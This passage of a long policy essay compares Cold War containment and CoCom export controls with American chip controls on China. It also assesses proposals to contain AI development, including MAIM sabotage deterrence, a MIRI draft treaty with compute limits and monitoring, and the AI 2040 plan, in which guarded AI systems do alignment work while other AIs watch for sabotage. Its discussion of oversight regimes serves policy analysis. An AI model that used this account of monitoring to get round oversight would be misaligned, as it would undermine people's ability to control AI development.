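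If the AI Overwatch Act passes, it will deal with the instability more directly than the creep. A president could no longer offer Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation, and Congress would have a chance to stop the sale of lesser ones. But statutes are harder to correct than regulations. Nvidia's best chips of 2026 will be ordinary in a few years, and legislators competing to look tough on China may be slow to allow their sale. The 18-month term is useful because it gives Congress a date to reconsider whether the ban is still worthwhile.

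### What Washington needs from its allies

The United States can't make an advanced chip by itself. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, and it is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes other essential equipment. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's best processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea lead in memory. This concentration gives the allies more power to deny technology to China than CoCom's members ever had to deny it to the Soviet Union, provided they all want to use it.

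America's allies and partners differ widely in what they fear. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its armed forces, so it has moved closest to the American position. South Korea and Taiwan are closer to the danger and more exposed to it, and they worry about provoking China or getting caught in a war between China and the United States. The Netherlands, on another continent, faces no direct Chinese threat. NATO's European members have become more concerned about China largely because it supports Russia.

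Trade makes agreement harder still. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix said his company could not recover from losing the Chinese market. China can also retaliate, because it supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony. It has told South Korean companies not to send American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths.

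CoCom's delegates in Paris made decisions that applied to every member at once. American officials now negotiate with one government at a time, which gives Chinese companies time to buy equipment before it is restricted. When the United States announced lithography restrictions before its partners did, Chinese companies stockpiled the machines that the Dutch government had not yet restricted. The partners' laws also vary. Japan avoids naming China as the target, and as of 2025 South Korea had passed no chip controls of its own, although its companies had reduced exports to comply with American rules. To keep the coalition together, the Biden administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send restricted equipment to their factories in China.

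#### The foreign direct product rule

When persuasion fails, Washington can use the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. The rule lets American officials apply their export laws to products made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. A factory in Taiwan that uses American design software and etching machines would then need an American licence to sell its chips to Huawei. The policy analyst Emily Kilcrease judges that almost nobody can make a chip without some American tool or software, so the rule could cover nearly every advanced chip.

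A related rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. American law normally applies only if those parts make up a minimum share of the product's value, often 25 per cent. In October 2023 the Biden administration cut the share to zero for advanced lithography machines. The December 2024 rules went further for some equipment and claimed jurisdiction if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, contained a single American chip. However, the administration exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption carried a clear threat to countries without such controls, and a former official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to restrict their sales only "under significant duress".

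The Match Act would put a deadline on that threat by giving allies 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, Washington could impose the restrictions on their companies itself. The bill targets immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than ASML's best but can still make fairly advanced chips with repeated exposures. It also covers spare parts and maintenance for machines already in China. Negotiators have replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that ASML get American permission.

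The Dutch objections are much like those European governments made to Reagan's pipeline sanctions. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Dutch ministers say The Hague, not Washington, should decide what Dutch companies export, and members of parliament have urged them to resist the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to make the case in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

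Washington has a better case now than it had in 1982. Lithography machines bear directly on military technology, unlike pipeline equipment, and a ban on new machines loses much of its effect if the maker keeps servicing the old ones. The method still has a drawback, because foreign companies can escape American jurisdiction by removing American parts from their products. Companies had a similar incentive in the satellite industry, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. Weinstein and the lawyer Kevin Wolf have proposed a new standing body on CoCom's model to coordinate the controls. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because it would make governments choose openly between Washington and their largest customer, and some might choose the customer. They also criticize bargaining with governments one by one, but do not explain how it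 can produce common rules in time.

### Do the controls work?

Lind and Mastanduno think controls on China will probably achieve less than controls on the Soviet Union did. Soviet civilian factories could not make good use of the Western technology they received. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly absorbed foreign technology and improved on it. China now supplies about 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells and of its lithium-ion batteries. If Chinese chipmakers can do the same with foreign chipmaking technology, each machine that gets past the controls will help China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union.

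Lind and Mastanduno give several examples from the chip industry. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it used the older kind to make 7-nanometre and then 5-nanometre chips. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC into its Mate 60 phone, which alarmed American politicians. Huawei is also building a research centre for chipmaking equipment, where the 30,000 employees include many engineers from ASML and American toolmakers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite being trained on fewer and weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more inventive, so the controls may be helping China in the long run.

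These examples are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023. Its success is therefore better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than of what a strict ban would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, rather than money. SMIC's 5-nanometre process also yields far fewer usable chips than TSMC's. And Beijing set up its large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably sped up that effort by giving Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia and ASML a reason to buy from local suppliers. ASML, which has several billion dollars of sales to protect, makes a version of this argument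 against the Match Act, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Defenders of the controls focus mainly on the quantity of compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in May 2026 that the controls preserve a large American lead in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, just as Nvidia gains if they have more, so neither company's view settles the question. But compute does limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, how large a model it can train and how many people or automated agents can use the model. A Chinese company with few chips could build an excellent model and still be unable to serve its own market.

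An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno roughly estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. A company with enough money and electricity can use the extra chips for one model, but a whole country would find it much harder to do this for everything, especially if its factories can't make up the shortfall. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was by then selling millions. Kessler was defending his own policy, and Chinese output has had more than a year to grow since, but his estimate would have to be many times too low for the American lead to disappear.

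#### Smuggling and the gap between models

Smuggling narrows the American lead but does not close it. Journalists found about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in China early in Trump's second term. At $30,000 each, a plausible price for such a processor, that would be about 33,000 chips. This is enough for several laboratories to train strong models, and far more than a weapons institute needs, but the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands. The true figure may be much higher, since reporters find only some of the trade.

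The traffic is hard to stop because a few processors fit in a shoebox and buyers can disguise themselves. American officials say that a Chinese buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it. A Chinese nuclear weapons institute has been on the American blacklist since the 1990s but still obtained Intel and Nvidia chips, some of which anyone could order from the shopping site Taobao. Allen contrasts this evasion with Washington's record of updating its rules about once a year. The Megaspeed case has also raised doubt about whether officials pursued what they knew. House Democrats have asked for records of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore that involved Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

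Tracking chips could help enforce the controls. Around the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI to install software that can locate its processors for American audits. The Chip Security Act would make some of this monitoring compulsory. Tracking would not find chips that smugglers had already moved or that a determined owner had disconnected, but an exporter would learn that a shipment had gone missing. CoCom's officials had no similar tool when Toshiba Machine's engineers installed the propeller machines, and nobody in the West noticed the work at the time.

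In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, a gap that both supporters and critics of the controls can cite. The controls have failed if they were meant to keep China from having powerful AI at all, since the Chinese army can use models far more capable than any available in 2022. They may be succeeding if the aim was to keep the United States ahead, though American companies also have more capital and had a head start. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls, and the same problem prevents a firm verdict on CoCom.

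The evidence supports distinguishing between chips and the machines that make them. A smuggler can carry a processor across a border, and a data centre in another country can rent one out, so chip controls need constant revision. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and its owner needs the manufacturer's parts and engineers to keep it working. China has spent heavily for years and still can't make one that matches ASML's. Controls on the machines are therefore likely to last longer, but they depend more on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies Congress is now proposing to regulate.

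## 2023 to 2026: proposals to contain AI itself

Chip controls limit what China can buy but leave American companies free to build more powerful AI. Since 2023 several writers have proposed restraints on the technology itself, which would bind American companies too. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, who later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, borrowed Kennan's word "containment" for his programme.

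### Suleyman and Kennan

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman warned that AI and synthetic biology would put enormous power into many hands. In a January 2024 article, *Containment for AI*, Suleyman argued that every important technology gets cheaper and spreads. Europe went from one printing press in the 1440s to about a thousand presses fifty years later. He considered nuclear weapons at best a "very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain and more states keep trying to build them. He expected AI to spread too, and concluded that people had to contain both its proliferation and the harm it does.

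Suleyman called for "a generational response akin to what the West mobilized" early in the Cold War, and compared the breadth of his programme to Kennan's. Later in the article he distinguished his idea of containment from Kennan's geopolitical one. He wanted a balance of power between people and their tools. He had no enemy state in mind and did not want to stop the technology.

Suleyman therefore took the scale of the Cold War effort as a model, but not its focus on an adversary. He also described Kennan's policy as a combination of hard power with economic and cultural pressure, based on laws and treaties. Kennan would have disputed this, since he had put politics ahead of force, had tried to stop the creation of NATO and later said that his staff had not appealed to law. The description better fits what other officials turned containment into. Kennan also had an explanation for why a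 contained Soviet Union would eventually change, whereas Suleyman gave no reason to expect a contained technology to become less dangerous and called containment only a first step.

His book ends with ten steps, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs summarize in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*:

1. Fund far more research on safety, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit AI systems to check that the safety measures work.
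3. Slow development to buy time, perhaps with export controls.
4. Persuade critics to build AI themselves.
5. Give companies a public purpose as well as a profit motive.
6. Have governments build technology, set standards and develop their own expertise.
7. Negotiate international agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties.
8. Win the commitment of the people who work on the technology.
9. Build popular movements for containment.
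10. Make the other nine steps work together.

The 2024 article adds licences for developers and guaranteed access to advanced systems.

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of these proposals naive. They argue that an international programme to make AI safe would face a much less tractable kind of problem than landing on the moon, one closer to ending poverty. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere. They are less critical of the sixth and seventh steps, which American and European legislators had begun to act on. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Coming Wave* in *Æther-ASOR*, judges most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of cost and bureaucracy, but credits Suleyman for admitting that the task is nearly impossible.

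The list's vagueness is probably a worse fault than its ambition, because a government could do almost anything and still claim to be following it. American chip controls on China would count as the third step, although Suleyman says rivalry is not his purpose. A company could adopt the fourth and fifth steps and still build AI as fast as its competitors. Suleyman has since written that Microsoft AI is working towards a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people. This is consistent with his article, in which he never asked anyone to stop building AI, and it shows how little the word "containment" rules out.

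### Four more detailed designs

Later proposals specify more clearly who would do what. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, recommend that great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that governments halt dangerous advances by treaty and includes a draft.

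The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". A month earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) proposed that the United States and China build a new détente on arms control for AI.

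Scher et al. and the AI Futures Project both want to delay superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend.

| Proposal | Aim | Main tools | Who enforces it | How long it must hold | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Containing spread, and limiting harm | Licences, audits, treaties, safety research, public pressure | Governments, companies and citizens | Not stated | None |
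| Hendrycks and colleagues | Containing development by great powers, and spread to terrorists and small hostile states | Threats of sabotage, chip tracking, protection of model weights | Each great power, against the others | Less than decades | Détente, then slow development under joint supervision |
| Scher and colleagues | Containing development | Limits on training, chip monitoring, research bans | The United States and China lead; any member may use force as a last resort | Possibly decades | A record of solved alignment problems, expert agreement and controls on misuse |
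| AI Futures Project | Containing development by slowing it | Joint control of chips, audited data centres, a shared ceiling on capability | The United States and China, inspecting each other | Until about 2040 | Confidence that AI is aligned |
| Ferguson | Containing spread, and restraining the race between two powers | An arms control treaty and a binding agreement among companies | The two governments | Not stated | None |

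### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other country. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists.

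They describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. A government would begin by spying on a laboratory's messages and staff. It could then covertly degrade a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. Next it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and then fire missiles, though the authors think missiles are probably unnecessary. A government could not easily protect its project by putting it underground, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build.

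To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell one another what would provoke each kind of attack, put large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. AI inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied. Terrorists and small hostile states would be harder to deter, so under the plan governments would keep chips and model weights from them. Sellers would need licences that identify each advanced chip and its recipient, and chips could check their own location and shut down abroad.

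Hendrycks and colleagues say their strategy echoes the Cold War framework of "deterrence, nonproliferation, and containment". They link containment to the competitive part of the plan, in which a country builds strength with chip factories, drones and immigrant scientists. Kennan also thought that containment depended in large part on the West's success at home, but by success he meant full employment and national confidence.

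The comparison with Mutual Assured Destruction is weak because the two threats have different triggers. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and nobody could mistake a nuclear attack on a city for something else. Under MAIM, a government would strike first, against research it believed posed "an unacceptable risk". In 1950 American officials drew opposite conclusions from the same figures on the Soviet economy. Two rival governments would have even more trouble agreeing on whether a training run was a bid for dominance or the next version of a chatbot. Inspections would help, but "Superintelligence Strategy" expects the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to admit inspectors.

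They do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope détente will take hold as countries grow rich from ordinary uses of AI. Governments could then jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. As a guide to acceptable risk, the authors cite the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They do not say who would certify that an AI project met such a standard.

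### A halt by treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues agree that a treaty needs verification and devote most of their proposed treaty to it.

Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and international monitors would have to approve and watch those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could still use existing models. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not quickly finish a banned run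 on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would let developers do more with the same chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The authors estimate that about 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to monitor many of them.

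The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours if there was good evidence of a violation. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in another country, whether or not that country had joined. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly, could not annex territory and would have to stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

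According to the draft agreement's commentary, governments could leave this threat unspoken, but stating it makes deterrence clearer and helps prevent abuse. The safeguard against abuse looks weak, however, because the council would review each attack only afterwards and decide by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The commentary cites the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference a year later, attacks on Iranian sites under inspection were part of the dispute that prevented agreement.

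The proposed treaty would be much harder to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing country would give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have succeeded for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. These conditions are more definite than the "mellowing" Kennan hoped for, but people could still argue for a long time about whether experts agreed.

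They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story in which the United States makes good choices and other countries act in their own interests. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the American government realizes it cannot slow its own companies without letting China overtake them, so it proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race.

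The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They assume that each government would cheat as much as it could with the remaining 1.5 per cent, and calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

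That calculation is one reason the planners want to finish within a decade or two. Another is the history of arms control. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran only about two years, so he would not count on an AI agreement lasting fifty. Better chips and algorithms will also make cheating easier over time.

In the early 2030s the two countries raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep these in secure data centres and set them to work on alignment. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for sabotage. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that the systems are aligned, people give them the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows.

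This would be a slowdown only compared with the alternative. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, note that the economy in the story roughly doubles every year and that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Some readers thought the plan was too weak. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such ideas. The reply was that the plan already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system was safe. The team also conceded that an alternative it calls Plan S, which would try to gain more than 25 years, might be better. Other readers thought that tracking chips already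 went too far and would create a "global panopticon", an objection Alexander answers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The objection applies more strongly to Scher and colleagues' treaty, under which officials would monitor people as well as chips.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger would not settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that kept a large American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement in the story for mostly letting each side see what the other is doing. When a worrying new method appears, the American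 president and Xi Jinping still have to bargain over it and threaten each other.

If the agreement fails, the plan's fallback is what Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The two countries would place or build their data centres so that neither government could break the deal and keep the chips. This resembles MAIM, except that both sides would have agreed to it beforehand.

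### Détente

Ferguson believes that a second Cold War, between the United States and China, has already begun, and he wants the two countries to move quickly to arms control like that of the 1970s. He has in mind models like Mythos, which Anthropic revealed in the spring of 2026. It found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic let more than fifty large organizations use it to repair their systems, instead of releasing it to everyone.

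He compares the position to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He argues that Chinese leaders may fear a crippling cyberattack and that they become more vulnerable the longer they wait. They might respond by taking control of trade through the Taiwan Strait, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties, and so gain power over TSMC's chip factories. He thinks such a crisis is closer than most experts assume.

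To avoid it, he proposes that the two countries use their joint lead to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. American companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He does not explain how either government would check what the other was developing. The two governments would have to move quickly, because Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months.

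Ferguson recognizes that Soviet leaders refused to discuss limits until they had caught up. He expects China to be different because its weakness exposes it to attack. But the Soviet Union was also weaker than the United States in 1946 and had reason to fear attack, and Stalin chose to build a bomb. China's leaders could reasonably make the same choice, especially if they doubted that Washington would keep its word.

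### Who would interpret these plans

Kennan lost control of containment partly because he never defined "counter-force". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, much depends on which projects count as "destabilizing", and each government would decide that for itself. An American president or a Chinese leader could cite the paper, without misreading it, to justify stopping the other country's project.

Scher and colleagues set numerical limits, which officials would find harder to interpret loosely. But under their draft, governments would assume that anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that broke the rule to improve its translation software would have the same legal status as one trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity. A precise limit makes a violation easier to prove, but officials would still have to judge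 how dangerous it was and whether it justified an attack.

The word "superintelligence" is also becoming less precise. In 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Scher and colleagues use the word for a future system that they say nobody should build yet, while American officials now use it for the technology they are promoting. Diplomats from the two countries could agree to control superintelligence and mean different things by it.

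### What governments have done

Meanwhile, the armed forces have been adopting AI quickly. On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), announced an "AI acceleration strategy" to create an "AI-first warfighting force across all ...". According to Ferguson, the strategy's keenest supporter is Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir. Sankar wants the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of public release and to use AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target.

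The war with Iran soon showed what this could look like. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days. Its officers used Palantir's Maven system and Anthropic's Claude to analyse data and find targets. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's role but still frightened America's adversaries. That fear matters for any plan that needs China's trust.

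By the time the war began, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over who may limit military uses of AI. It had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

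The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. During the Cold War, the government's reliance on private arms makers helped limit the state's power. Anthropic tried to limit that power more directly by setting conditions on what it sold, and so far the Pentagon has resisted with some success.

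On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Trump said the force would secure American leadership and protect American lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that he had not specified its powers or any oversight.

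Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security. But the trade commission normally protects consumers, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that Trump also promised to consult public interest groups and religious organizations. It is too early to tell whether the force will restrain AI companies, help them or do neither.

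After a summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

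Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments keep such a promise, they could still develop and spread AI, because it would restrict only how their armed forces use it.

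### How far this resembles 1950

Paul Nitze, who directed the writing of NSC 68, would recognise some of this. Officials measure safety by the size of the American lead, so they treat any Chinese advance as a reason to do more. The people with the most detailed plans also expect a crisis to give them an opportunity. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that political change comes during crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. NSC 68 became policy this way after North Korea invaded the South.

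The AI Futures Project hopes that a frightening AI model will have the same effect for Plan A. But a crisis over Taiwan is at least as likely to favour the Department of War, which already has a strategy, staff and suppliers. MIRI has only a draft treaty, which China would have to sign.

The comparison fails in other respects. Containment was already American policy when Nitze changed its meaning in NSC 68. No government has adopted Suleyman's programme or any of the four later designs, so the armed forces have had no single doctrine to take over. The military's interest in AI also predates these proposals. In 2017, six years before *The Coming Wave*, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which led to the system it used in Iran. Hegseth wants AI because he expects it to help win wars, and he would want it even if nobody had suggested containing it. Calling his strategy the militarization of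 containment would greatly overstate the influence of Suleyman and Hendrycks.

These plans also include force from the start, whereas Kennan gave military power a secondary role that others later expanded. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on sabotage, and Scher and colleagues include air strikes in their treaty. A government could cite either plan accurately to justify attacking a data centre. Both plans limit the purpose of such attacks, but those limits would hold only if governments respected them in a crisis, when each feared that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage.

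Nitze's team planned to attempt talks with Moscow after the build-up. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project need China as a partner from the beginning, because China and the United States would inspect each other's data centres. This makes their plans more like the nuclear agreements that American and Soviet diplomats negotiated in the 1960s than like NSC 68.

### What delay could achieve

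Supporters of a halt or slowdown reply that the record of containing the Soviet Union is a poor guide to their plans. American officials limited Soviet expansion and waited for the Soviet Union to weaken, whereas people would use a delay in AI to work on the problem that made the delay necessary. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that delay would allow people to prepare for superintelligence and work on the problems it raises. He would use the time for alignment research, as would Scher and colleagues, who also mention unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

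The argument is sound but incomplete, because people also have to use the time well. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how long alignment might take, and nobody else can do so reliably. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially and still not be enough. They reject the idea that early AI systems could quickly solve alignment for us, because those systems might be neither trustworthy nor capable enough. The AI Futures Project relies on such systems, kept under guard, because it doubts that any agreement will last long enough for humans to do the work alone. If it is right about agreements and Scher and colleagues are right about early AI systems, neither plan would succeed as written. Even then, some delay would probably be better than none, unless it pushed AI development into secret projects.

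Supporters also argue that negotiated limits don't require an enemy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence for this, since the two superpowers wrote much of it together while remaining rivals. Ferguson adds that a country saves money and lowers the risk of war when it agrees to limits with a rival. But the plans still require someone to coerce countries that refuse to join, which could create new enemies. A government whose data centre was bombed under Article XII would probably see the treaty as directed at its country, not just at a technology.

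Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding limits as political support grows. The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 are steps of that kind.

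## How a technology differs from a state as a target

Kennan's policy depended on four facts about the Soviet Union: its leaders could weigh a threat, its economy could decline, its armies were in known locations, and Americans wanted little of what it had to sell. AI differs in all these respects, and each difference changes what we can learn from the Cold War.

### Nobody to deter

In 1946, Soviet leaders decided that keeping their troops in Iran was not worth the trouble, and decades later Gorbachev could change policy for the whole Soviet Union. A technology cannot make such decisions, so governments that want to contain AI have to put pressure on the developers, companies and states that build it. No president or chief executive can change policy for all of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues estimate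 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Kennan's advice to be firm and let the opponent save face still applies to talks between Washington and Beijing, but success in those talks would settle less than success with Moscow did in 1946. The record of CoCom becomes more relevant, because an AI company can make the same excuse as Toshiba Machine, that a competitor would go ahead if it held back.

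Companies are easier to deter than the Kremlin was, because they have investors, bank accounts and employees who can go to prison. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort in frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but says the figure is speculative. States are harder to deter. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to punish a foreign violator. That may be true, but the punishment would fall on a country, and a policy meant to contain AI development would start to look like an effort to contain a rival.

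### No regime to mellow

Kennan expected the Soviet Union to weaken from within over time, but waiting does not weaken AI. Chips get faster and methods improve, so the systems governments fear become cheaper to build. Patience was one of containment's great strengths, but with AI it helps only if people put the time to use.

Safety research could provide the missing condition for ending containment, as Scher and colleagues intend. But nobody can test alignment methods on a superintelligence before someone builds one, so experts would have to judge the methods by how they work on weaker systems. Investing in safety could also increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, as in a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes.

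Alternatively, the halt could end by political decision, if governments declared the remaining risk acceptable or decided that the limits cost too much. Scher and colleagues also foresee a worse ending, in which leaders who suspect a secret project abroad consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The halt would then end because people had stopped trusting it, regardless of what researchers had achieved.

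Deciding when control should begin is just as hard. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development by itself, and so recommends acting early. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell officials when they can stop. If they impose controls without knowing where the danger begins, they may still not know when they consider lifting them. Nitze's staff failed to work out what victory in the Cold War would mean, and that failure is therefore a stronger warning for AI containment than it was in 1950.

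Supporters of control could answer that a policy can be useful even if it never ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no end date. But it has lasted partly because enriching uranium has remained difficult, whereas an AI agreement would have to last while the activity it banned became easier every year.

### Wanting the benefits

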